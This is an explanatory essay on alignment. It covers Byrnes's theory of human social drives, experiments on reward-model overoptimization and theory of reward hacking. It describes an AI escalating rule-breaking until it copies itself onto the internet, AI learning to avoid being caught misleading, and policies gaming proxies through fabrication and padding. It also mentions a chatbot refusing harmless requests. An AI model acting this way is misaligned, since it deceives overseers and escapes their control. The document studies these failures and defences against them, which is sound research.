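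Byrnes contrasts people with such systems in his story about the supernatural being and the aliens, from *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The first offer would prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV but put a speck of dust in one alien's eye, and Byrnes accepts. The offers then get worse each day, though he never suffers any outward consequences for accepting one. He refuses the last offer, which is a bubble tea in exchange for vaporizing a planet.

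Byrnes imagines an AI in a laboratory with the same kind of opportunity. It bends a few rules at first, gets what it wants and isn't caught. Each success makes it more willing to break rules, and eventually it tries something drastic, such as copying itself onto the internet. Byrnes would have had the same chance to learn that harming aliens benefits him. But the thought of their suffering is unpleasant to him in the same immediate way as a stubbed toe, so pressing the button always has a downside for him, while the AI's rule-breaking has one only if someone catches it.

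A reward that depends on thoughts doesn't necessarily make anyone kind. Curiosity, for example, depends on what one already knows and expects, yet Byrnes thinks giving an AI curiosity makes the danger worse.

Nobody has run the alien experiment, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of how they would act. One reader thought that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button. Byrnes agreed that some would, but said he uses human kindness only to show that a reward system *can* produce it. A few people who would reliably refuse are enough to show that. To explain why *most* people are fairly kind, he would need to show that the mechanism is strong in most people, which the story doesn't do.

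### Why getting away with harm might not teach indifference

The thought of a suffering alien may be unpleasant the first time, but Byrnes still has to explain why it stays unpleasant, because learning usually gets rid of reactions that turn out to be mistaken.

*Against empathy-by-default* responds to a 2023 theory by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who suggested that empathy arises by accident. The brain represents "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" in similar ways, so the good feeling attached to one spreads to the other. Byrnes compares this to a child who likes tofu and sees feta for the first time. The child may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but will learn the difference after one bite. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy watching someone else get one, but should soon learn that watching brings none of the physical pleasure. Byrnes concludes that lasting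 empathy needs something to protect it from being unlearned.

Byrnes proposes selective updating as the protection. When a real person is present, the detectors respond and the brain uses their signals to correct the predictor. When nobody is present, the predictor still makes predictions, but the brain doesn't update it.

Suppose Anna cheats a business partner who lives abroad. She pictures his dismay and feels uncomfortable, although she can't see his face. If the predictor were still learning, the missing face would count as evidence of a false alarm, and the predictor would respond a little less the next time she thought of him. After a few years of fraud, thinking about her partner might affect her no more than thinking about a chair. If learning were switched off, she would be as uncomfortable after the hundredth fraud as after the first.

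But Anna has other ways to feel better. *Social drives 1* points out that Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to avoid noticing suffering as well as to relieve it. She could stop thinking about her partner, decide that he is an enemy who deserves it, or persuade herself that he is too rich to mind. Selective updating would prevent her from gradually becoming numb, but it would not prevent these responses.

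Byrnes now thinks he overemphasized this safeguard. In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he stands by his description of the alien case but says that pausing updates doesn't generally make anyone kind. It matters more that the reward responds to the right thing, in this case one's belief about whether the aliens are happy. Pausing updates only preserves whatever reaction is already there. For example, someone with a phobia of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones and remain terrified.

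### The cost of feelings that stop updating

Phobias are a fairly mild example of what can go wrong when feelings stop updating. A feeling about a concept such as helpfulness may also generalize badly to situations the person never encountered while learning it.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* mentions the case of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith. This might count as helping him, because he could be happier afterwards, or as the opposite, because he would hate the idea now. Byrnes thinks that a person deciding whether this would help him would consider the case, notice how each part of it felt, and gradually reach a view. An AI that had learned a fixed liking for "helpfulness", with no social drives of its own, might settle the question more or less at random. Byrnes expects new technology to create many stranger cases.

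Continuing to update causes a different problem. The signal that trains the feeling is a proxy, and in new circumstances it will sometimes reward the wrong thing. When it does, further learning trains the feeling in the wrong direction. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this as a choice between two options that both seem unacceptable. Byrnes leans toward continuing to update, partly because he thinks people mostly do this.

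That answer makes the safeguard look fairly small. If people's feelings mostly keep changing with experience, only a narrow part of compassion can be exempt from updating, perhaps the part that recognizes someone as a person. The same post says some people start caring about bees after reading a blog post or because their friends do. So beliefs and admiration can extend sympathy to new creatures without face-to-face experience, and presumably withdraw it too.

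### Why approval may not teach honesty

A boy tells his mother that he has brushed his teeth, and she smiles. She would also have smiled if he had only wet the toothbrush. Approval depends on how a person comes across, so Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes had already argued in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that an AI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

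This is a problem for any plan to make AI honest by giving it Approval Reward and choosing whom it admires. Suppose it admires a scrupulous man called Hugh. Hugh will express approval of some conduct that is honest and some that only looks honest. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to get Hugh's approval by whatever means work.

Byrnes is more hopeful about honesty that begins with some other desire. He gives the example of Bob, who could become a proud wine connoisseur in two ways. Bob might take up wine because his friends admire people who know about it. Or he might love the taste, come to admire people who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes thinks pride in being honest can develop in the second way, starting from a dislike of confusion. Someone who hates being confused comes to admire people who explain things truthfully and clearly, and then takes pride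 in being one of them.

His evidence is mostly his own experience. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he's right. If he wanted only their approval, he would do the opposite. But he describes himself as more scrupulous than average, and people are often wrong about their own motives. Better evidence would be a finding that people who hate being confused are more honest than others who care equally about being liked. If he is right, though, the desire for approval makes people honest only when combined with a desire that isn't social.

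### Other explanations for robust kindness

Having many drives may make people kinder, because each can limit the harm that the others do. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks Sympathy Reward alone would lead a powerful AI to make everyone feel good whether they liked it or not, for example by strapping them to tables and giving them heroin. In people, Approval Reward pushes against such plans. It also helps stop people from looking away from a friend in distress, because they like to think of themselves as compassionate. Shard theory, which Alex Turner helped develop, goes further and holds that experience leaves people with many separate values, each of which becomes active in particular situations. Byrnes finds it an unsatisfying explanation of why people aren't ruthless. But drives can also reinforce one another's faults, as when a planter's desire for money and his desire for his neighbours'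 respect both gave him reason to support slavery.

People may also be too limited to exploit their own rewards thoroughly. A man who craves admiration could devote his life to an elaborate fraud that makes him look like a hero, but he would have to plan it, remember his lies and resist the temptation to stop. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* similarly argues that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them from change. Byrnes doesn't believe such limits are the main reason people aren't ruthless. These limits can't be the whole reason, since people who are capable of planning a fraud often have no wish to commit one.

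People may also have become hard to fool. As *Social drives 1* notes, anyone who cares about your feelings gives you a reason to fake them. In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection should favour distrust of people who do favours without real generosity or guilt, because such people are less likely to be reliable later. If raters are suspicious enough, the easiest way for a learner to seem kind for thirty years may be to become kind. The experiments on flattery suggest that this suspicion is weak in brief encounters. It may work better among people who have known each other for years and have seen how the others behave when kindness is inconvenient.

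Repeated dealings and punishment could produce good conduct even among selfish people. *Alignment is social*, from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. The reader who doubted Byrnes's alien story similarly thought people behave well largely because they depend on one another and because others usually catch and punish those who don't. His examples of what happens without such checks were the colonization of Africa and the United Fruit Company's conduct in Latin America. Byrnes agreed with this too, again because he was claiming only that robust kindness is possible.

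*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that kindness comes from the way people understand one another. On this view, we constantly simulate other people to get along with them, and doing what we expect them to want feels good even when they are strangers. If so, an AI that became better at simulating people might also become kinder. Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta challenges the hypothesis, because a good feeling that came only from the simulation should fade unless something continued to reward it.

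Millidge now puts much more weight on culture and reasoning. In his reply to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that people learn much of their morality from the society around them and then extend it by thinking. With repeated exposure, a conclusion that began as an argument can become an intuition. His example is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever most increases everyone's well-being, which he says hardly anyone found intuitive before the eighteenth century. He also points out that we can test compassion against history instead of imaginary aliens, and that most people who lived alongside slaves accepted slavery.

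His history is slightly oversimplified. The Chinese philosopher Mozi urged people to care impartially for everyone more than two thousand years ago, and Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, preached against owning slaves. But they were unusual, and slavery is still a serious problem for an account that relies on detectors for faces and voices, since slaves had both. Byrnes can reply that owners regarded slaves as unimportant or avoided thinking about their feelings, but then something besides the detectors determined whom the owners pitied.

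Byrnes's main answer to Millidge is that people absorb culture because their social drives make them want to, and that they especially copy people they admire. He also thinks every moral movement draws on feelings people already have. Reformers can appeal to compassion or a sense of justice, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no existing feeling would support it. This is a good reason to think culture needs innate drives to work on. But the same drives can support slavery in one century and its abolition in the next, so how culture directs them matters a great deal.

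### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Batson (2009) argues in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* that feeling concern for someone in need makes us want that person to be better off as an end in itself. In a 1986 experiment, he, Jim Fultz and others had students read notes from a lonely young woman and then gave them a chance to spend time with her. Students who felt more empathy offered more of their time, even when they believed nobody would know their decision.

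By Byrnes's account, these students might still have been acting partly from pride, because people can imagine onlookers even when they act in secret. An experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1988 deals with this better. Participants expected to be able to spare another person from electric shocks, but some then learned that the person would no longer receive any. Someone who wanted to feel proud of helping should have been disappointed to lose the opportunity, but those who felt empathy were about as pleased as if they had helped. This supports a Sympathy Reward that is distinct from Approval Reward, though it can't show whether the two come from the same circuit.

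USC Dornsife reports that people came to care more about someone whose happiness researchers had linked to rewards for the participants themselves. The effect was subtle, but it continued after the rewards stopped. This seems to conflict with Byrnes's claim that desires soon disappear when they no longer predict reward. But he also suggests that we start to treat people as friends when good things happen around them, and after that their happiness would be rewarding in itself. Researchers could test these interpretations by following people for months to see whether the concern fades.

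People with psychopathy grow up among the same laws and moral teaching as everyone else. If culture and punishment were enough to make people kind, we would expect them to be much kinder than they are. This suggests that something innate also matters. It doesn't show that what they lack is sympathy or the desire for approval, because many of them are also impulsive and respond weakly to punishment.

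Byrnes uses twin studies to argue that how parents raise a child matters less than people think. He says identical twins who grow up with different families in the same country have personalities about as similar as those of twins raised together. But such twins still share a culture, so the studies can't measure how much culture matters. Byrnes accepts that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his life among the Yanomami, a people of the Amazon, would probably have had quite different goals.

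If people are kind mainly because they can't pursue their rewards very well, cleverer people should be less kind. In experiments published in 2019 by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, groups of more intelligent players cooperated more when they played the same game repeatedly. But cooperation was profitable in the long run, so clever selfish players would have cooperated too. A fairer test would use single encounters in which players gain by cheating and nobody can find out. Even that test would cover only the range of human ability, so it wouldn't show whether kindness based on approval could survive much greater power.

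When people feel no sympathy, as in slavery and other forms of contempt, it is unclear which step in Byrnes's circuit fails. In *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, Fiske (2009) argues from brain-imaging research that people have to recognize another mind before they can empathize with it. That recognition resembles the flag's role in Byrnes's circuit. If the flag stays off when someone looks at a person he despises, he isn't reacting to that person as a person. If it comes on but the reward has the wrong sign, he sees a person and enjoys the other's suffering. The two failures would probably need different remedies.

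Finding the flag would help most, and Byrnes suggests doing this by locating one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and examining each group of neurons it sends signals to. The group that acts as the flag should become active when someone merely thinks about an absent friend. To test selective updating, researchers would also need to show that the connections feeding this group change when a person is present but not when the friend is only imagined.

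## Experiments on optimizing language models against a reward model

Researchers can train copies of one language model against the same reward model, optimize some copies more strongly than others, and see when the answers stop getting better. They can't run the same experiment on people, because nobody can raise the same child twice under different amounts of pressure to please.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early experiment in which researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, some with a tight limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point and others with a loose one. People then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually higher scores from the reward model indicated worse summaries.

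Measuring this decline precisely, for many reward models, would take a huge number of human comparisons. Later researchers therefore looked for a cheaper judge.

### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as the truth, and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with both models. Because the policy never had access to the gold scores, the researchers could use them to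 track quality as the proxy's score rose.

The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, much as a salesman might write a thousand compliments and use the one most likely to please a particular customer. This method leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning changes it, as in ordinary preference training.

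The experiments measured optimization pressure by KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9.

One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water?

| Answers to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
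|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise as there are more responses to choose from, but the gold score fluctuates. A clear pattern appears only in the average over many prompts.

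### The rise and fall

Gao and his colleagues found that the averages follow two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R(d) be the average gain in gold score over the starting model, measured in standard deviations. Then:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. The researchers fitted both numbers to the data separately for each method. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

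With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where the gain is α²/4β = 1.25 standard deviations. This corresponds to a KL of 6.25, or choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would require choosing from about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model. It also uses far more KL for the same improvement, so the same KL can mean very different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

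The early rise matches the toy case with three answers, where the score was a good guide near the starting model. Even there, some high scores are only lucky errors. But if the errors were just ordinary random noise, quality would rise more slowly than the score and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy would reward length without limit, and the policy would keep adding words long after they stopped helping.

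The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n curve after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for selections from up to 60,000.

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before quality fell. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a more capable learner doesn't automatically exploit its rater more. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and neither policy could manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

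The problem also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length.

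### How much optimization the data can support

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and his colleagues got better results with more comparisons, but they found no simple formula for how much better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxy reward models did little better than chance.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a formula. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. The training data contains M comparisons, and K is the most KL divergence that the developers allow. The average gain in true quality over the starting model then satisfies:

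gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the upper limit. K matters because a policy that has to stay close to its starting model can't concentrate on the best answers, however much the developers know about them. The other quantity reflects how much can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average no more than 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The data gives no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. So the policy can at best pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

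With σ = 1 and p = 1, the numbers come out as follows.

| Comparisons (M) | Highest useful K | Ceiling on the gain | Best-of-n choice with the same K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 | about 16,000 answers |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 | about 160,000 answers |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 | about 1.6 million answers |

A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only one standard deviation.

Now suppose a developer has 3,000 comparisons but allows a K of 13.3. The ceiling stays at 4.2. The policy can move further from its starting model, but the data don't show which of the more distant answers are good. A perfect scorer would give an average rating to an answer on which it had no information, so training wouldn't favour it. Real reward models give some unfamiliar answers high scores by mistake, and harder optimization is more likely to find them. The extra optimization therefore can't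 raise quality above the ceiling, and may well make the answers worse. Aouad and his colleagues therefore advise developers to let K grow in step with log(pM).

The formula doesn't predict when quality will start to fall, or how far. It also doesn't guarantee that a policy will get near the ceiling, although the researchers prove that one can come within a factor of about √2 of it with well-chosen comparisons and plenty of data. Developers also don't know p. If only one answer in a thousand were relevant to a typical prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a K of just 6.4 and a gain of 3.6. The formula is therefore more useful for working out how fast the limit grows than for finding its value.

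To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to real users' prompts, about a third of which concerned coding. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy.

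For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 percent for a curve based on √M and 57 percent for a straight line in M. Across all three sizes, the √(log M) curve explained between 97 and 99 percent when the labels were clean, and about 95 or 96 percent when the researchers added realistic noise, which reversed a third of the labels.

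So returns to data diminish steeply, at least in this setting. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because plain log M explained 99.0 percent for the smallest proxy, practically as much as the square root did. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies, at least with clean labels.

The advice about K has less support. Choosing from 8,192 answers gives a K of only about 8, so the experiment couldn't show what happens at 13.3, the value in the last row of the table. The researchers also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers they had already generated, instead of training a policy.

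### What overoptimized text looks like

The 2020 summaries are very bad. The heavily optimized summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics opens with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a complaint about the effect on his fitness and a rude demand for a change of policy. Posts about a landlord who won't repair a fridge and a roommate who pockets the rent get nearly the same summary. In most of the published examples somebody is being stubborn, often "despite tried reasonable compromise", and the summary usually ends with a plea for help. The policy had found a formula that the reward model scored highly, and repeated it with small variations.

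A reader would notice this at once, but more recent examples are fluent enough to go unnoticed. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxies from the same two families. The proxies had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were about equally accurate. The researchers then asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

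| Policy and training | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, before | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama policy, before | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 30% | 98% | 2% |

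Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy tended to give high scores to confident detail, so its policies, which already made things up, kept doing so. The Llama proxy gave high scores to signs of diligence, and its policies learned to explain how to look up the answer instead of giving it. A developer could not have predicted these opposite faults from the proxies' accuracy alone.

Between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Some of that unmatched gain came from formatting and longer responses. In one pairing, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or parts of words). Beyond a certain point, further training mostly failed to improve the gold score, but the score did not collapse, which Wang and his colleagues attribute to the KL penalty they used throughout.

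Levelling off isn't guaranteed, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers the researchers could mark as right or wrong. After training on a proxy reward, its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and far more legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

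Not every irritating chatbot habit comes from overoptimization. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert thinks such refusals mostly reflected how cautious developers were at the time, though people blamed too much RLHF. If so, the training had produced roughly the behavior developers asked for.

### Limiting the pressure

According to Lambert, the main defence in practice is the KL penalty. It limits the damage without improving the reward model. In the 2022 experiments, it worked much like stopping training early, since at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers suspected that this depended on their training settings.

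A limit on KL also rules out good answers that are far from the starting model. To do without this limit, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly searched for answers that the reward model scored highly, then trained it to lower those scores while still matching the recorded human choices. The summaries this model picked from several candidates beat human-written ones 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The policy moved a long way from the data and still did about as well as the leading methods, or better, so distance alone does no harm if the scores remain reliable.

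### Asking several reward models

Another defence is to score each answer with several reward models and distrust any answer whose scores vary widely. Suppose that four out of five models give one answer a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3, while all five give a second answer 0.8. Averaging the scores favours the first answer, by 1 to 0.8. Taking the lowest score favours the second, by 0.8 to −3. A compromise that subtracts half the variance of the scores from their average also favours the second, by 0.8 to −1.

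*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules with five proxies that differed only in the random details of their training. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, a realistic error rate for human raters, using five proxies improved the final gold score of best-of-n by up to about 75 percent over using one. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization even when choosing from 12,500 answers, while plain averaging did. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

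Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are versions of one formula:

combined score = −t × log(average of e^(−r/t))

Here r is each reward model's score, and t controls how pessimistic the rule is. A very large t gives the plain average, and a t close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the average minus 1/(2t) times the variance, so t = 1 subtracts half the variance.

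Pessimism helps only if at least one of the reward models penalizes the fault. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used the lower of two scores, from proxies in different model families, and got worse results than with a single proxy. Judges from another model family preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent without the second proxy. In some runs without a fix, responses more than tripled in length, but penalizing length did no better than adding the second proxy, at 60 percent. One plausible reason the pair failed is that neither proxy could check facts, so both could give a high score to an impressive fabrication.

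### Better and fresher judgments

Extra data helped more in the same experiments. When Wang and his colleagues used proxies to pick the best of 64 answers, the share of the gain in proxy score that reflected no real improvement fell from 42 percent with 5,000 comparisons to 25 percent with 20,000 and 17 percent with 80,000. The comparisons have to be new. In the 2022 experiments, training on the same data four times did not help, while using four times as much data helped substantially.

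It also makes sense to collect human comparisons of the latest policy's answers, because the old reward model's training data covers those answers least. Developers can then retrain the reward model on these comparisons and repeat the process. If the reinforcement learning curve holds in every round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

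Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and found diminishing returns. Most of the methods they tried improved little after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original model was also safer, because a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

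Spot checks can also help. Wang and his colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score for a random sample of answers and deducted points from those the proxy had badly overrated. Checking 20 percent of answers with a mild penalty raised the policy's win rate from 67 to 71 percent. Checking 2 percent with a penalty ten times as harsh barely raised it. The researchers think rare, severe penalties make training erratic because a few penalized answers dominate each update. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to supply the gold scores, perhaps by paying experts to spend longer on a small sample.

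Developers still need a way to tell when to stop optimizing. Lambert describes a check in which Anthropic split its human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one of them, and scored the policy with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against. But the check would not detect a preference for long answers that is present throughout the comparisons, because longer answers would raise both scores.

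### When the truth is itself a model

The same difficulty affects the experiments behind the formulas. Like Aouad's team, Gao's team used a model as the standard for a good answer, so they could measure how a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how the gold model departs from what people want. Gao's team calls this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved, so a gold model that predicted their approval perfectly would also have given the hand a high score.

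The limitation probably makes overoptimization look milder than it is. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, which looks like an improvement. Human readers also saw the decline in the 2020 summaries, and the legal model's answers were wrong by an ordinary test, so the decline is not an artefact of using a model as the judge. The fitted curves and the position of the peak are less certain, because real people also disagree with one another and change their minds.

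The riddle shows how far a gold model's judgment can be from a sensible reader's. The model scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and the description of a pothole and the damage it does to passing vehicles at 0.55. By the experiment's standard, the pothole answer, found by searching through 30,000 answers, was better than the correct one.

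## When maximizing a proxy does harm: the theory

The results of the language model experiments depend on the particular models and data the researchers used. A few theorists have asked more generally when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off.

### What happens to the things a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several features of the world but can mention only some of them to a robot. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The robot keeps raising a proxy that depends only on the features the person mentioned.

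If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose the robot has finished but one omitted feature is still slightly above its floor. Lowering that feature would free some resources without affecting the proxy. The robot could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished.

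Their example is a platform that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Variety and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and interactions.

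Suppose revenue and interactions start at 2 each, variety and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below zero. True value starts at 16. At first, the system can use spare attention to raise revenue and interactions. Once that runs out, it has to cut variety and well-being to raise them further. If it treats the members of each pair alike, true value peaks at 20, when all four features are at 5. True value then falls to about 14.1, when the proxy reaches its maximum and variety and well-being are at zero.

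Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be as large as you like if the lowest possible value of some omitted feature is low enough. The result requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy this condition.

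### Neth's example

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the proof about omitted features but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for harm. He illustrates this with a world that has only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty therefore takes twice as much to produce as the one before. In the best possible state, x and y are both about 3.32, and the true value is about 6.64.

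Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximizes happiness alone. Beauty falls to zero, which leaves 19 units of resources for happiness. Happiness and true value both end at log₂ 19, or about 4.25, whatever the world's starting state. The table assumes that the optimizer uses up spare resources before it cuts beauty.

| Starting point (x, y) | True value at the start | Highest true value on the way | True value when the proxy is highest |
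|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25 |

Maximizing happiness makes the better world clearly worse and the poorer world slightly better. Both worlds would have ended up much better if the maximizing had stopped early. In the poorer world, happiness can rise from 2 to 4 without any loss of beauty, but gaining the last quarter of a point eliminates all of it.

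The result also depends on the floor, which is how low beauty can fall. If beauty could fall to −1, true value would end at about 3.3, which is worse than either starting point. With a floor of −10, it would end at about −5.7. Neth first objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove only that harm would follow if floors were low enough. In the poorer world the floors aren't low enough, although the example satisfies compactness.

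He also objects that compactness excludes any case with a limit on how bad things can get. One could map x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Maximizing happiness would still sacrifice beauty and leave the better world worse off, but compactness would no longer hold.

### When to expect harm

Neth proposes two conditions of his own. Minimal Balance holds if the best possible state always keeps some omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does harm. Both worlds in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one that starts at (3, 3) satisfies Actual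 Balance.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. We already know that omitted features end up at their floors, and the condition adds that this would be worse than what we have now. But people can sometimes check whether the condition holds. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications as a proxy for successful research. Its members can ask whether any number of papers would make up for the papers having no significance. If not, they have a reason not to maximize the count, though they can't tell from the argument how soon the harm will begin.

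As remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the robot leave features the proxy omits as they are, or letting the person revise the proxy regularly. In their model, a person who always directs the robot to trade what currently matters least for what currently matters most will eventually reach the best state. Neth replies that someone who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy.

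He has more hope for what he calls "chill optimization", which means stopping when things get worse, looking for a better proxy and starting again. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving, but even that is hard to get if the damage takes years to appear or might have another cause. With an AI system, people must also still be able to switch it off.

### Whether any proxy is completely safe

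In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower true value. This standard is more lenient than unexploitability, because an unhackable proxy may rise while true value stays the same.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The kitchen still earns nothing, but a higher score never means fewer clean rooms.

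That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. The coin-tosser has the higher average score, 0.5 compared with 0, but it cleans only half a room on average while the other robot cleans a whole one.

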